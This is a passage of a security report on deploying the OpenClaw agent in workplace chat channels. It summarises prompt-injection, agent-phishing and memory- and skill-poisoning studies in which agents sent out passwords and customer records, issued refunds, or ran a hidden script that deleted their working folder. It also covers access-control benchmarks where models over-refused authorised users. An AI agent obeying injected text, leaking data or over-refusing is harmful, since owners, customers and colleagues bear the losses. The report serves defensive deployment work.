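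The coding figures probably overstate the danger to an ordinary team. The attacker program practised on the scenarios it later faced and had 200 attempts at each, whereas real attackers usually don't know their target's set-up and risk detection each time they try. But OpenClaw's code is public, so an attacker can learn much about it without accessing the team's server.

The coding results also depend on which model answered. When a request looks like hacking, Anthropic's software sometimes passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the test with the stronger attacker, it passed on about 64% of Fable 5.1's requests. All the successful attacks came from those requests, not from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the attacks in the requests passed on, since those may have been the strongest. An operator who chooses a model for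 its resistance to injection should find out whether another model sometimes answers in its place.

Anthropic's filters inspect tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. They cut the stronger attacker's success rate from 56.87% to 12.80% of attempts, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios. In the browser test, these filters and a second check on the agent's actions together stopped every attack. Anthropic describes the filters as part of its own products, so a team that connects OpenClaw to the same model may not have them.

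Most models from other companies did worse on the fixed collection. After 15 attempts, the best of them, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a failure rate of 9.2%, and most of the rest were between 24% and 53%. The comparison is slightly uneven because Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model also failed more often when attacks came through tools and outside content than when a user typed them.

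A more expensive model isn't always safer. OpenClaw advises operators to use the best tier available, but the stronger coding attacker succeeded in 19% of attempts against Claude Sonnet 5 and 91% against the more expensive Opus 5, when both models could reason before answering. Without reasoning, Sonnet 5's rate rose to 40%. The advice may also be out of date for the cheapest models. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a large improvement in Claude Haiku 5.5, released in October.

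These figures also go out of date. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 stopped every attack in 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's software, and that its failure rate on Gray Swan's collection was 2.0% after 15 attempts. By September, the collection had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Opus 5's failure rate was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed the test to include answers from older models, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, released later that month, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every injection test.

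### How small rates add up

If each attempt has probability *p* of success and the attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If *p* is 0.5% and an attacker makes 200 attempts, 0.995<sup>200</sup> is about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The chance passes 50% at the 139th attempt.

A single edit to a web page gives an attacker 200 attempts in less than seven months if a scheduled job reads that page every morning. An attacker can also send one email to 200 agents. Each operator then faces a risk of only 0.5%, but the attacker has a 63% chance of compromising at least one agent. The 0.5% rate applies only when an agent reads a competent attack, though, and most pages contain none.

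Published results show that real attempts aren't fully independent. One of these results comes from an older test of Claude Opus 4.6, which VentureBeat reported when the model came out in February.

| Model and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Chance of a success by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, fixed collection | 0.4% | 15 | 6% | 5% |
| Fable 5.1, web browser | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |
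| Sonnet 5, coding, first attacker | 0.3% | 200 | 45% | 18% |
| Fable 5.1, coding, first attacker | 9.26% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 78% |
| Opus 4.6, controlling a screen | 17.8% | 200 | Nearly 100% | 79% |

The formula gives too high a figure each time because some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. In Fable 5.1's first coding test, all 200 attempts failed in nine of the 40 scenarios, and the average success rate across all 40 was 9%. When scenarios differ in this way, putting the average rate into the formula gives an upper limit. The limit no longer holds if the attacker learns from each failure, because later attempts are then more likely to succeed.

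For the example team, the exact percentage matters less than the number of attempts the team allows. Even a 0.1% success rate gives an 18% chance of at least one success in 200 independent attempts. The team shouldn't rely on the model alone to prevent an outcome it can't accept even once.

### Phishing an agent's inbox

A polite email can be enough for an injection attack. Varonis' *Phishing for Lobsters* (2026) describes four tests of an OpenClaw agent that monitored a company-style Gmail inbox. Varonis, a security company, had filled the inbox with invented but realistic material, including passwords and customer records. It ran the agent on Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, first with ordinary productivity instructions and then with added rules about phishing and checking senders' identities.

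| What the email asked for | Productivity instructions only | With safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Login details, supposedly for a team leader | The agent sent them | The agent sent them |
| The week's customer list | The agent sent it | The agent sent it |
| A visit to a link to claim a gift card | The agent opened the page and entered made-up details, then recognised the fraud | The agent refused |
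| Permission for a malicious timesheet app | The agent stopped before granting it | The agent stopped before granting it |

The agent sent the login details to an outside Gmail address. They included keys to a cloud account, database passwords and server access. The customer list covered 247 businesses. In the first test, the agent acknowledged in its reasoning afterwards that it had broken the rule about checking identities.

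The agent was better at spotting suspicious technology than suspicious people. It examined the timesheet app's sign-in request and found that it led to a dubious site, but it didn't question an ordinary request from someone who claimed to be a colleague. Varonis attributes this to a lack of social context. A person might wonder why a team leader was using a private address, which the agent could also see.

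Varonis calls these attacks agent phishing and distinguishes them from indirect injection. The distinction helps when choosing a defence, since a filter for hidden instructions may let through a plausible business request. In both cases, however, a stranger's text causes the agent to disclose data, so the result is the same for a threat model. The operator had let the agent act on incoming mail, which in effect allowed anyone with an email account to send it requests.

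Varonis states that the safety rules reduced the rate of compromise, but doesn't report the rates or how many times it ran each test. The tests therefore show that these failures can happen with two models from early 2026, but can't be used to estimate how often they do.

Reco, another security company, describes a true case of indirect injection. A customer-records agent running Claude Fable 5 read a record with an instruction planted in it, and then looked up an unrelated company's business. Its operator had told it to treat the contents of records as data and never to follow instructions in them.

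### Text that stays

Injected text that changes the agent's persistent state, such as its memory or skills, needs to succeed only once. The damage may come weeks later, when somebody else makes an ordinary request.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, measured what happens after such a change. They ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini with local files, a working Gmail account and a test-mode account at the payment company Stripe, so no money moved. Of the 12 harmful outcomes they chose, six were leaks, for example of customer records or a passport scan. The other six were actions that are hard to undo, such as issuing refunds, deleting emails or sending a false contract termination in the owner's name.

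The researchers first altered one of three kinds of persistent state:

- **Knowledge** is what the agent has noted in its memory file.
- **Identity** covers the files that describe the agent, its owner and its rules.
- **Capability** means its skills.

They then made a request that could lead to the harmful outcome, nearly always in a new session. An attack counted as successful only if the agent acted without asking for confirmation. The table shows how often that happened, averaged over five runs.

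| What was altered | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.0% | 25.0% | 36.7% | 26.7% | 24.6% |
| Knowledge | 44.2% | 80.8% | 83.3% | 89.2% | 74.4% |
| Identity | 33.1% | 63.1% | 75.4% | 85.4% | 64.3% |
| Capability | 55.4% | 57.7% | 71.5% | 88.5% | 68.3% |

The altered files changed what the agent treated as normal. In one case, the researchers added a false memory that refunding many customers at once was routine. The agent, which would ordinarily have asked first, then issued such refunds without asking. In another, they added their own address to the owner's profile as a backup location. The agent later uploaded credentials there, apparently because it treated the destination as approved by the owner.

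An investigator could easily misread either incident. In the log of the second session, they would see a permitted person making an ordinary request and the agent consulting its own files. To find the cause, the team would need to know when each line of those files changed and what the agent was reading at the time.

Agents accepted between 87.5% and 100% of the false memories, depending on the model, and between 65.4% and 96.2% of the changes to identity files. But the researchers sent these changes as chat messages over Telegram and installed the altered skills themselves, so the study doesn't measure how often a web page could make the same changes. The OpenClaw case that MITRE describes shows that a web page can do so. Persistent text can also change after the agent has saved it, as with the editable document in the study by Shapira and colleagues.

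All four models are now old. Newer ones resist injected instructions better in many tests, but those tests mostly measure whether a model follows an instruction it has just read, and a false memory contains no instruction. The closest later evidence comes from So and colleagues, who found that GPT-6 Sol and other models usually acted on a mislabelled login in their shared memory. That test involved different software, but it suggests that newer models still tend to act on false information in their memory.

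### Protecting the agent's memory

Wang, Tu and colleagues tested three defences that add safety advice to the agent's files on Sonnet 4.5, the model that had done worst. The table shows how often attacks succeeded.

| Defence | Nothing altered | Knowledge | Identity | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risk in the memory file | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
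| Safety rules in the instruction file | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| A skill with a checklist to use before acting | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

The checklist worked best, probably because it made the agent examine each action just before taking it. But it had little effect unless the software loaded it at the start of every session, because the agent didn't use it unprompted. An operator who only installed such a skill could wrongly believe that the agent was protected.

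The researchers also tried "file protection", an instruction to be cautious about changing the memory and identity files and to wait for the owner's approval. Across the four models, it cut the share of malicious changes that the agent made from 87% to 5%, but it also cut the share of legitimate changes, such as noting a contact's details, from 100% to about 6%. The models followed the instruction by blocking nearly all changes, because they couldn't tell which ones were safe.

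Wang, Tu and colleagues conclude that an agent's safety trades off against its ability to learn, because the files that let it improve are also the ones an attacker wants to change. This is right when the model has to judge changes by itself. The figures may exaggerate how much learning a team would lose, though, because an agent that waits for approval is following its instructions, and a person could then approve the change. Whether that is practical depends on how many notes the agent tries to save each day and whether anyone reads them carefully, since a false memory about refunds would be easy to miss in a list of 30.

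File protection is only text in the model's input, and with it in place Sonnet 4.5 still made 16.8% of the malicious changes. A file permission that stops the agent's account from writing to the file wouldn't depend on the model's judgement, but it would also stop the agent from saving anything useful there.

State other than memory also needs protection. One of OpenClaw's built-in tools lets an agent schedule jobs that continue after the conversation ends, and another, in an owner's session, lets it change a few settings, including which model it uses. The May guidance recommends denying both tools to any agent that handles untrusted content.

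### Skills are text and code

A model can refuse to follow a malicious instruction in a skill, but it may run a script included in the skill without reading it first.

*Your Agent, Their Asset* compares the two. The table shows how often an attack succeeded once the altered skill was in place.

| Model | Malicious text in the skill | Malicious script in the skill |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.0% | 100.0% |
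| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.0% | 98.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 77.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.3% | 100.0% |

Opus 4.6 resisted nearly all the malicious text but none of the malicious scripts, because the harmful part of the scripts never passed through the model. GPT-5.4 did somewhat better against scripts because it sometimes read one first and refused to run it. In one test, a skill correctly looked up information about an internet address while its script deleted the agent's whole working folder in the background. The agent reported the answer without noticing that its memory and instructions were gone.

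This also explains why the checklist did so little against altered skills. The agent would have checked the request, found a harmless lookup and gone ahead.

Malicious skills have appeared on ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry. Wang, Tu and colleagues cite two reports by security companies from early 2026. Koi Security found 341 malicious skills, and Snyk counted 1,467 malicious payloads in a study of agent skills. The totals don't conflict, because one skill can contain several payloads. Neither total measures how many people installed the skills, and both predate changes to the registry's checks.

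A skill's description is therefore a poor guide to whether the skill is safe. The example team would have to read every script in the folder and any that the skill downloads later, then reread them after each update. For a short skill, it may be quicker to write a new one. OpenClaw can also pick up changes to a skill in the middle of a session, so the team should control both which skills it installs and who can edit the folder, which on day one includes the agent itself.

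### The content row of the grid

Injected content could cause each outcome on the team's list. "Inferred" marks cases where the researchers made the first change through a chat message, so injected content alone has not been shown to produce the whole result.

| Outcome | Published case | What makes it possible in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing data | Varonis: emails led OpenClaw to send out passwords and a customer list | The shell can read credentials and transcripts, and several tools can send them out |
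| Altering or destroying data | Wang, Tu and colleagues: a script in a skill deleted the agent's working folder | The shell can change files, and the repository token can change the code |
| Acting in someone's name | Inferred, from Wang, Tu and colleagues: agents with false memories sent unauthorised emails from the owner's account | The agent can post in Slack and commit code with the team's token |
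| Changing later behaviour | MITRE: injected text planted lasting instructions in OpenClaw | The agent can write to its memory, instruction files and skills |
| Exhausting money or service | Inferred, from Wang, Tu and colleagues: an agent with a false memory issued refunds in bulk | The agent can schedule jobs and start helpers that run up the model bill |

The third case is an inference from Sonnet 4.5's success rate for altered memories, which was 89.2%. Two of the 12 scenarios were emails in the owner's name. If those had always failed, the rate could not have exceeded 83.3%, so some must have succeeded. The fifth case is the weakest match, because refunds cost the owner money in a different way from a large model bill.

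On day one, only the model's judgement can stop injected content from causing any of these outcomes. Reducing the senders to 12 would leave the row unchanged. Turning off the web tools would remove the most open route, but the shell could still download pages. Logs, repository files, quoted messages and skills would also still bring in text that nobody on the team wrote.

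## Why workplace channels widen the gap

The example team opened its agent to the whole workspace on the first day. Other teams probably widen access in steps: one developer tries an agent in a private chat, colleagues want it in the team's channel, and eventually somebody opens it to the company. Suppose the example team had followed these steps and run the same 20 ordinary requests after each one to check that the agent still worked.

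| | Private chat | Team channel | Whole workspace |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who share the agent's authority | 1 | 12 | 150 |
| Functional tests passed | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| People who can change the code only through the agent | 0 | 0 | 138 |
| Ways for one person to reach another's conversation | 0 | 132 | 22,350 |
| Chance that an attacker takes over at least one of their accounts in a year | 0.5% | 6% | 53% |

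The third row assumes all 12 developers may change the code themselves. The fourth pairs each person with every other person, because OpenClaw's defaults let a conversation with one sender reach everyone else's transcripts. The last row uses an invented risk of 0.5% per account.

No test fails at any step, because none of the 20 requests depends on who else can message the agent.

### OpenClaw's warning about shared workspaces

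OpenClaw's May 2026 guidance warns that when everyone in a Slack workspace can message an agent, any accepted sender can make it use its tools, and one sender's text can affect files, devices or answers that other people rely on. If the agent holds sensitive credentials or files, any accepted sender may also be able to extract them. The maintainers recommend using separate agents with few tools for team work and keeping agents with personal data private.

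The same guidance accepts an agent shared within a company if everyone who uses it is inside one trust boundary, such as a single team, and the agent does only business work. It should run on a dedicated machine, virtual machine or container, with its own operating-system account, browser profile and service accounts. Nobody should sign it in to a personal Apple or Google account or a personal password manager.

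The example team of 12 could meet these conditions in an afternoon. The full workspace can't, because a dedicated server doesn't remove the differences between its users. Most of the practical advice is about keeping employees' personal data away from the company's agent, which is a separate problem from keeping one colleague's work away from another.

OpenClaw's September trust model keeps much the same rule but has no separate warning about Slack. An operator who reads only the newer page has to work out that a workspace of 150 people probably breaks the rule.

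Some chat services start with looser settings than Slack. OpenClaw's November overview mentions a few workspace channels that trust workspace membership by default, and gives ClickClack, a self-hosted chat service, as an example. According to OpenClaw's *ClickClack* page, the agent accepts messages from any human member and answers in group channels without waiting for a mention. A new member can therefore direct the agent with their first message, or trigger it by accident.

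Slack's defaults are stricter. In addition to the usual pairing, channel allowlist and required mention, OpenClaw's *Slack access control* stops the agent from responding to group direct messages.

### Equal permissions for people of unequal authority

When one person uses an agent privately, the agent's permissions can match that person's own. In a company, a developer may change the code, an accountant may see the invoices, and a guest may do neither. OpenClaw gives all accepted senders the same permissions unless the operator restricts tools for particular people, so the operator mostly relies on the model to recognise when one person's instruction should outrank another's.

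Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, tested how well models do this. The latest version of their benchmark, Muses-Bench, covers 26 models and three kinds of work:

- **Conflicting instructions:** several users with different levels of authority send requests, and the model has to choose which to follow and then carry them out.
- **Access control:** the model guards something restricted, such as a salary database, and has a list of the people who may see it.
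- **Scheduling:** the model finds a meeting time for several people, some of whom don't reveal all their constraints at first.

The table gives the scores of five of the newer models, each out of 100.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Privacy | Serving authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
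| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 75.6 | 92.2 | 97.6 | 74.8 | 73.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 87.1 | 86.6 | 94.9 | 78.2 | 67.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |

The best models were good at choosing which instructions to follow, but conflict between users still made them worse at following those instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol met 94.2% of the requirements when users agreed and 86.8% when they didn't. For Qwen3.5-397B, the figures were 92.4% and 82.0%.

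These tests are easier than a real workspace in one respect, because the model is told each user's level of authority. The example agent has no such list and would have to guess from names, titles and tone, and titles can mislead. In a further test of four older models, Yang and colleagues usually gave the highest authority to someone with a junior title, and told the models that authority followed ownership of the task. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3% to 63.6%, while the other three models' accuracy hardly changed. The same mismatch between title and authority arises when an intern runs the release schedule and a director from another department asks for a change.

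Telling the model who everyone is may not help much. When the researchers added a register of verified identities, roles and authority levels, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, Qwen3-30B improved by 7.3 percentage points but Claude Sonnet 4.5 got worse by 5.8.

Keeping track of several people seems to be hard for models in itself. Scheduling success fell as groups grew from 2 people to 20. When a single organiser spoke for everyone and the calendars and constraints stayed the same, success rose by 15 to 32 points in all four older models.

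### Answers that the wrong people read

Suppose the company's chief financial officer asks the agent, in a channel with 40 members, whether the budget would cover another engineer. The agent looks up the salaries and gives a correct answer that includes the team's average pay. Every access check succeeds because the officer is allowed to see the payroll. But the other 39 members can also read the answer, as can anyone who joins the channel later and scrolls back, even though they may not be entitled to that information.

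*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, recommends that an agent's permissions be consistent with those of the people who will see its output. In the officer's channel, the agent could then use only information that all 40 members are allowed to see, so it could not use the payroll.

An agent in a shared channel faces a conflict that gets worse as the channel grows. To help everyone, it needs every permission that any member's work requires (the union of their permissions). To answer in the channel without revealing anything improper, it may use only the permissions that all the readers share (the intersection). A new member may enlarge the union or shrink the intersection, which can widen the gap between them but never narrow it. In a channel with a guest from outside the company, the shared permissions may cover little more than the channel's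 own messages.

According to South, no popular protocol supports agents that serve a group of people with different permissions. OAuth, the usual way for one program to get access to another on a user's behalf, assumes an individual user. A team that wants its agent to account for each member's permissions therefore has to build much of that support itself.

Answering the officer in a direct message would keep the figure out of the channel, but not necessarily private, because OpenClaw's default setting puts everyone's direct messages in one shared session.

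ClickClack has an optional feature, off by default, that widens the audience further. An operator can give each of the agent's sessions a discussion channel, which OpenClaw creates as a public channel. People there talk to a side session that can read the main session's history and pass messages to it on request. The software stops the side session from reaching any other conversation, whatever the model does. But a developer who said something in the main session, meaning it only for the agent, may not realise that colleagues in the channel can now ask about it. Another feature, also off by default, posts the agent's tool calls, including details of the commands, as permanent messages in the channel.

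### Access control over ten rounds

Muses-Bench tests whether an agent gives in when someone without permission asks. This failure is simpler than the officer's problem, which the benchmark doesn't cover because it scores what the agent tells each user separately. Some of the 216 scenarios have no attack, and in others a user falsely claims permission, applies pressure or plays a role.

The privacy score is the percentage of unauthorised users to whom the agent neither gave protected information nor promised access. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 after one round of conversation and 91.1 after ten, which means it had failed with about one unauthorised user in eleven by the tenth round. Colleagues who share an agent talk to it for months, so a team that tests each account with a single question would see something like the first figure and could miss later failures.

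GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 on privacy but only 60.4 on serving authorised users. It failed to give about 40% of them what they were entitled to, and some of its high privacy score comes from refusing too much.

User satisfaction could also be a misleading guide to privacy. Of the 26 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 served authorised users best, with a score of 97.5, but had the lowest privacy score, 77.3. A team that tried several models and kept the most helpful one would have picked the one that leaked most. GLM-5.3 scored above 92 on both measures, so the trade-off isn't inevitable.

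The users are simulated and most scenarios include an attack, so the scores don't measure how often leaks happen in an ordinary office. Muses-Bench doesn't include GPT-6 or Claude Fable, and both may do better.

### Taking the decision away from the model

*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) uses Muses-Bench to test software that makes access decisions outside the model. Ordinary code first reads the list of who may see what. A planning step then prepares guidance for each user, and a separate copy of the model answers each user without seeing the others' conversations. Finally, a program searches every reply for protected text and replaces the reply with a refusal if it finds any that the reader isn't authorised to see.

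| Model | Privacy before | Privacy after | Serving authorised users before | Serving authorised users after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.6 | 100 | 59.7 | 98.9 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 100 | 100 | 71.5 | 99.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94.0 | 100 | 69.7 | 99.1 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 99.5 | 100 | 25.7 | 58.9 |

The perfect privacy scores are limited evidence of privacy, because the test counts a leak only when a reply contains the protected text, regardless of capitalization, and the final program blocks exactly those replies. Neither the test nor the program would catch an agent describing a salary in other words.

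The improvement in service is more convincing, and it seems to come from answering each user separately. Separation did little for privacy, however. Before the final search, DeepSeek's replies scored 93.2, compared with 92.6 without any of the new software. Presumably the separate copies still received some of the protected information. Withholding the payroll from a copy would protect it better than searching the copy's replies, because a copy can't reveal what it never receives.

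Fan and colleagues report that their software makes the model process far more text, because it repeats parts of the input for every user. Answers from DeepSeek still arrived 11% sooner, because the copies ran at the same time. Their access tests also cover only what the agent says. On the example server, this kind of search could keep the repository token out of Slack, but a guest could still have the agent use the token without seeing it.

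### Membership that changes by itself

The example team could go from 12 senders to 150 without changing the agent's settings. Suppose the team allows the agent in one private channel, whose members are the 12 developers. Over six months, managers and project partners join, and then somebody adds all staff to make announcements easier. Everyone in the channel can now direct the agent.

OpenClaw advises operators to judge a room by its members instead of its type. An operator can reasonably let any member of a private room of trusted people start the agent, but should set an allowlist of senders or require a mention in a room that strangers can join. This advice is sound when the operator applies it, but the people who later invite new members usually aren't the agent's operators and may not know what it can do. In effect, anyone who can add people to the channel can give them access to the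 company's code.

Hosted agents have the same difficulty. One is Claude Tag, Anthropic's agent for Slack, which is in public beta. According to Anthropic, anyone in a channel where it has been added can address it by default, though an administrator can limit it to people in the customer's Claude organisation. Anthropic's *Configure per-channel access* explains how to set the agent's access across all of Slack, in one workspace or in one channel. The agent can therefore have less access in a channel with guests, which is harder to arrange with OpenClaw's single set of permissions. Even so, a person who joins a channel can use whatever access the agent has there.

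Departures are easier to handle because many companies automatically remove a leaver's accounts, and a person without a Slack account can't message the agent. But any job the leaver scheduled will keep running, and the agent's notes from their conversations will stay in its memory.

### Guests, partner companies and other bots

A workplace channel also brings in text from people who can't start the agent themselves. Slack lets two companies share a channel, so half of a thread may come from people whose accounts the other company manages. By default, the agent receives this text along with any request made in the thread.

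Filtering such text has proved unreliable in the past. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-41358* (2026), OpenClaw versions before 2026.4.2 didn't apply the sender allowlist to Slack thread history, so messages from people outside the list still reached the model.

Other bots are common in workplace channels, where they announce failed builds, new support tickets or customer emails. In Slack, OpenClaw accepts a bot's message only if the operator has listed that bot for the channel, or if one of the owners named in the settings is a member of the channel. The second condition is a sensible precaution against bots talking to each other unsupervised, but an owner who joins a channel to read an announcement may cause the agent to start accepting messages from a bot there.

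In ClickClack, the agent ignores other bots unless the operator enables and lists them. But older ClickClack servers don't mark which authors are bots, so the default setting can let bots' messages in as if people had written them.

The agent may read a channel before anyone there asks it anything. When someone invites it to an allowed Slack channel, it posts a short introduction based on the channel's name, purpose and any recent messages it can see. An operator can turn this off.

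### Faults in the Slack integration

Restricting the agent to certain workspace members works only if the software enforces the restriction correctly. OffSeq's *CVE-2026-100575* (2026), a copy of a public vulnerability record from 26 September, describes a failure in group direct messages, where people who weren't on the allowlist could start the agent and reach tools and data meant only for authorised users. The record rates its severity 8.7 out of 10. An attacker needed only an ordinary account and no help from anyone else. Version 2026.8.1 fixes the fault.

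The fault probably affected a minority of installations, because OpenClaw ignores group direct messages in Slack unless the operator turns them on, and Slack doesn't let the agent see a group conversation it hasn't joined. The fault would matter to the example team only if the team had restricted access to 12 people, turned on group messages and stayed on an older version. A guest in a group conversation with a developer and the agent could then have given the agent instructions.

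Another fault in the same integration also let workspace members get past restrictions. GitLab's *GHSA-x2ff-j5c2-ggpr* (2026), from March, describes how OpenClaw accepted some responses to Slack buttons and forms before it had fully checked the sender, so an unauthorised member could put text into an active session. The fault didn't by itself give that person control of the server.

There were four published faults between March and September, including the unfiltered threads and the allowlist that matched display names. The number may partly reflect how many researchers study OpenClaw. In a private chat with one person, though, there are no colleagues who could gain access through such a fault.

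### Company credentials and a popular agent

The same mistake does more harm at work. A developer's agent at home might hold a token for a hobby project, whereas the example agent can change code that the company's customers run. Its cloud key is read-only but could still expose customer records, which the company may have promised in contracts to protect.

A shared agent also tends to collect credentials. When someone in sales asks for last month's figures and the agent can't get them, the obvious fix is to give it access to the sales system. Each addition is reasonable for the person who asked for it, but everyone else who can message the agent can then use that access too. After ten such requests, the agent may have wider access than any employee.

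From the outside, this looks like success because more people use the agent each month, fewer requests fail, and people thank the team. If the company measures the number of questions answered, it counts an answer to the wrong person as a success and a refusal that protected a colleague's data as a failure. Anyone trying to improve the numbers then has a reason to remove the restriction that caused the refusal.

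### The case that workplaces are safer

There is a reasonable argument that colleagues on a workplace channel pose less risk than strangers on Telegram. A company knows who its employees are, its systems keep logs, and employees who misuse them can lose their jobs. Colleagues also mostly trust each other, usually with good reason.

Verified accounts establish who is asking, which helps against outsiders and impostors, but they don't establish what that person is allowed to access. The guest who asks for a private file has a genuine account, and so did the people who could get past a restriction because of the four Slack faults.

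Logs help less with agents than with people. South points out that services often record an agent's action as the user's own, which makes it hard to tell who did what. The example has the opposite problem, because the repository records the same token for all 150 senders. An investigator would have to match the time of a change with the gateway's transcripts, and on day one the agent can alter those transcripts.

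The threat of discipline probably deters most employees. In the laboratory study by Shapira and colleagues, the researchers were invited to attack and had nothing to lose, so ordinary colleagues should behave much better than those researchers did. Discipline has less effect on guests, who answer to another employer, and none on the author of a malicious web page. It also can't prevent unintended harm, such as the harm from the finance officer's question.

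Mutual trust is the best of these arguments, and OpenClaw's maintainers accept it for a single team. But trusting someone not to cause harm is different from giving them a right to see everything. A company may trust its receptionist completely, for example, and still not show them the payroll.

Another advantage of a shared channel over a private chat is that other people can see the requests, and someone may object when a guest asks for a list of passwords. The example team would lose this advantage whenever people used direct messages, which reach the same agent with the same permissions.

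As far as senders are concerned, the case for the workplace is convincing for the 12 developers in a private channel, whose agent holds nothing they couldn't all see. It is much weaker for the 150, who have different levels of access and include nine people the company doesn't employ.

### A private chat, a workplace channel and a public room

The table compares a typical agent in each setting. The rows on credentials and suspicion are judgements about what operators usually do.

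| | Private chat | Workplace channel | Public room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can direct the agent | One operator | Members, who change over time | Anyone who joins |
| Knowledge of who they are | Good | Usually good | Poor |
| Who reads the answers | The operator | Members with different access | Anyone |
| Outside text | Web pages, email and files | The same, with messages from guests, partners and bots | The same, with messages from strangers |
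| Credentials | One person's | The company's | Few, if the operator is careful |
| Operator's suspicion of senders | Low, with good reason | Low | High |

The gap between a configuration that works and one that is safe may be widest in workplace channels, even though the average sender there is far less hostile than in a public room. The agent in a workplace channel can often change the company's code, and the familiar names make it easy to overlook how many people share that access. A public room would be the most dangerous of the three settings if its agent had the same tools and credentials, but few operators would knowingly give strangers that much access.

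None of Muses-Bench, the study by Shapira and colleagues, and the study by Chen, Dong and colleagues compares these three settings directly. In a narrower comparison, Yang and colleagues repeated their access-control scenarios with four older models, but had each user talk to the agent without the others present.

| Model | Privacy, several users | Privacy, one user | Serving authorised users, several users | Serving authorised users, one user |
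|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 78.3 | 89.6 | 97.4 | 100.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100.0 | 68.1 | 60.3 | 99.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98.2 | 94.0 | 55.1 | 63.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 96.9 | 88.5 | 89.6 | 98.8 |

All four models served authorised users better when those users were alone with them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less private information when it was alone with the attacker, but the other three leaked more. GPT-5.2 went from no leaks to leaking in 32% of conversations. Yang and colleagues suggest that the presence of legitimate users had reminded those three models of the rules.

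A busy channel therefore doesn't always make a model more careless, and for some models a guest's request may be riskier in a direct message. The comparison doesn't show which setting is safest overall, because the agent guarded the same information and had the same list of authorised users each time, and moving from a private chat to a workplace channel usually changes both.

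## Choosing controls and what each one costs

OpenClaw's maintainers advise operators to settle identity first, scope second and the model last, and the example team's grid shows why. Shortening the list of senders can close whole rows, and removing tools or credentials can close whole columns, including the cells for injected content, which the sender list cannot affect. A better model or a stricter instruction makes some outcomes rarer but closes none of the 20 cells.

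A control outside the model also works the same way however a request is worded, whereas an instruction not to change the code may work 500 times and then fail. The software can also lose an instruction, as happened with the deleted inbox. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), a case study from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), therefore recommends enforcing approvals through the system wherever possible. Instructions are still worth writing because they take little effort and prevent many accidents.

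For an outcome the team can't accept even once, the limit should come from the operating system, the network or the service that issued the credential. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns organisations not to rely solely on safeguards in the model or the agent framework. OpenClaw's gateway is part of such a framework, and IMDA cites a count of more than 400 published vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical.

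### Seven controls compared

The table shows the effect of each control applied alone to the agent as installed, where all 20 cells are open. A control closes a cell if the agent can no longer cause the outcome, whatever the model does. It narrows a cell if only part of the outcome remains possible or if someone else now has to take part.

| Control | Effect on the grid | What the team gives up |
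|---|---|---|
| A separate gateway for people outside the team, without the team's credentials | Narrows the 10 cells for other staff and guests | Shared memory, and time to maintain a second server |
| No tools except one for reading files | Closes the 4 cells for altering data and narrows the other 16 | Running tests, changing files, web searches and scheduled jobs |
| A sandbox for all conversations | Narrows the 12 cells for disclosing data, altering data and changing later behaviour | Easy use of the server's own files and programs |
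| Approval before each command | Narrows the same 12 cells | Speed, and most work overnight |
| Narrow, short-lived credentials | Narrows the 8 cells for disclosing and altering data | Tasks that need wider access, and time to build the system that issues credentials |
| Limits on network traffic and message destinations | Narrows the 8 cells for disclosing data and acting in someone's name | Unplanned web access, and posts to other channels |
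| A reader agent for untrusted text | Narrows the 5 cells for injected content | Detail, and the cost of extra model calls |

### Separate gateways

If the team and the rest of the workspace have separate gateways, a guest's message never reaches the agent that holds the team's credentials. Each gateway needs its own operating-system account, and preferably its own machine, because otherwise a shell on one could read the other's files. The separation also fails if somebody copies the repository token to both gateways.

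Running two agents on one gateway takes fewer resources than giving each its own gateway, but it separates them much less. According to OpenClaw's *Tool and agent permissions*, agents on the same gateway can message each other by default.

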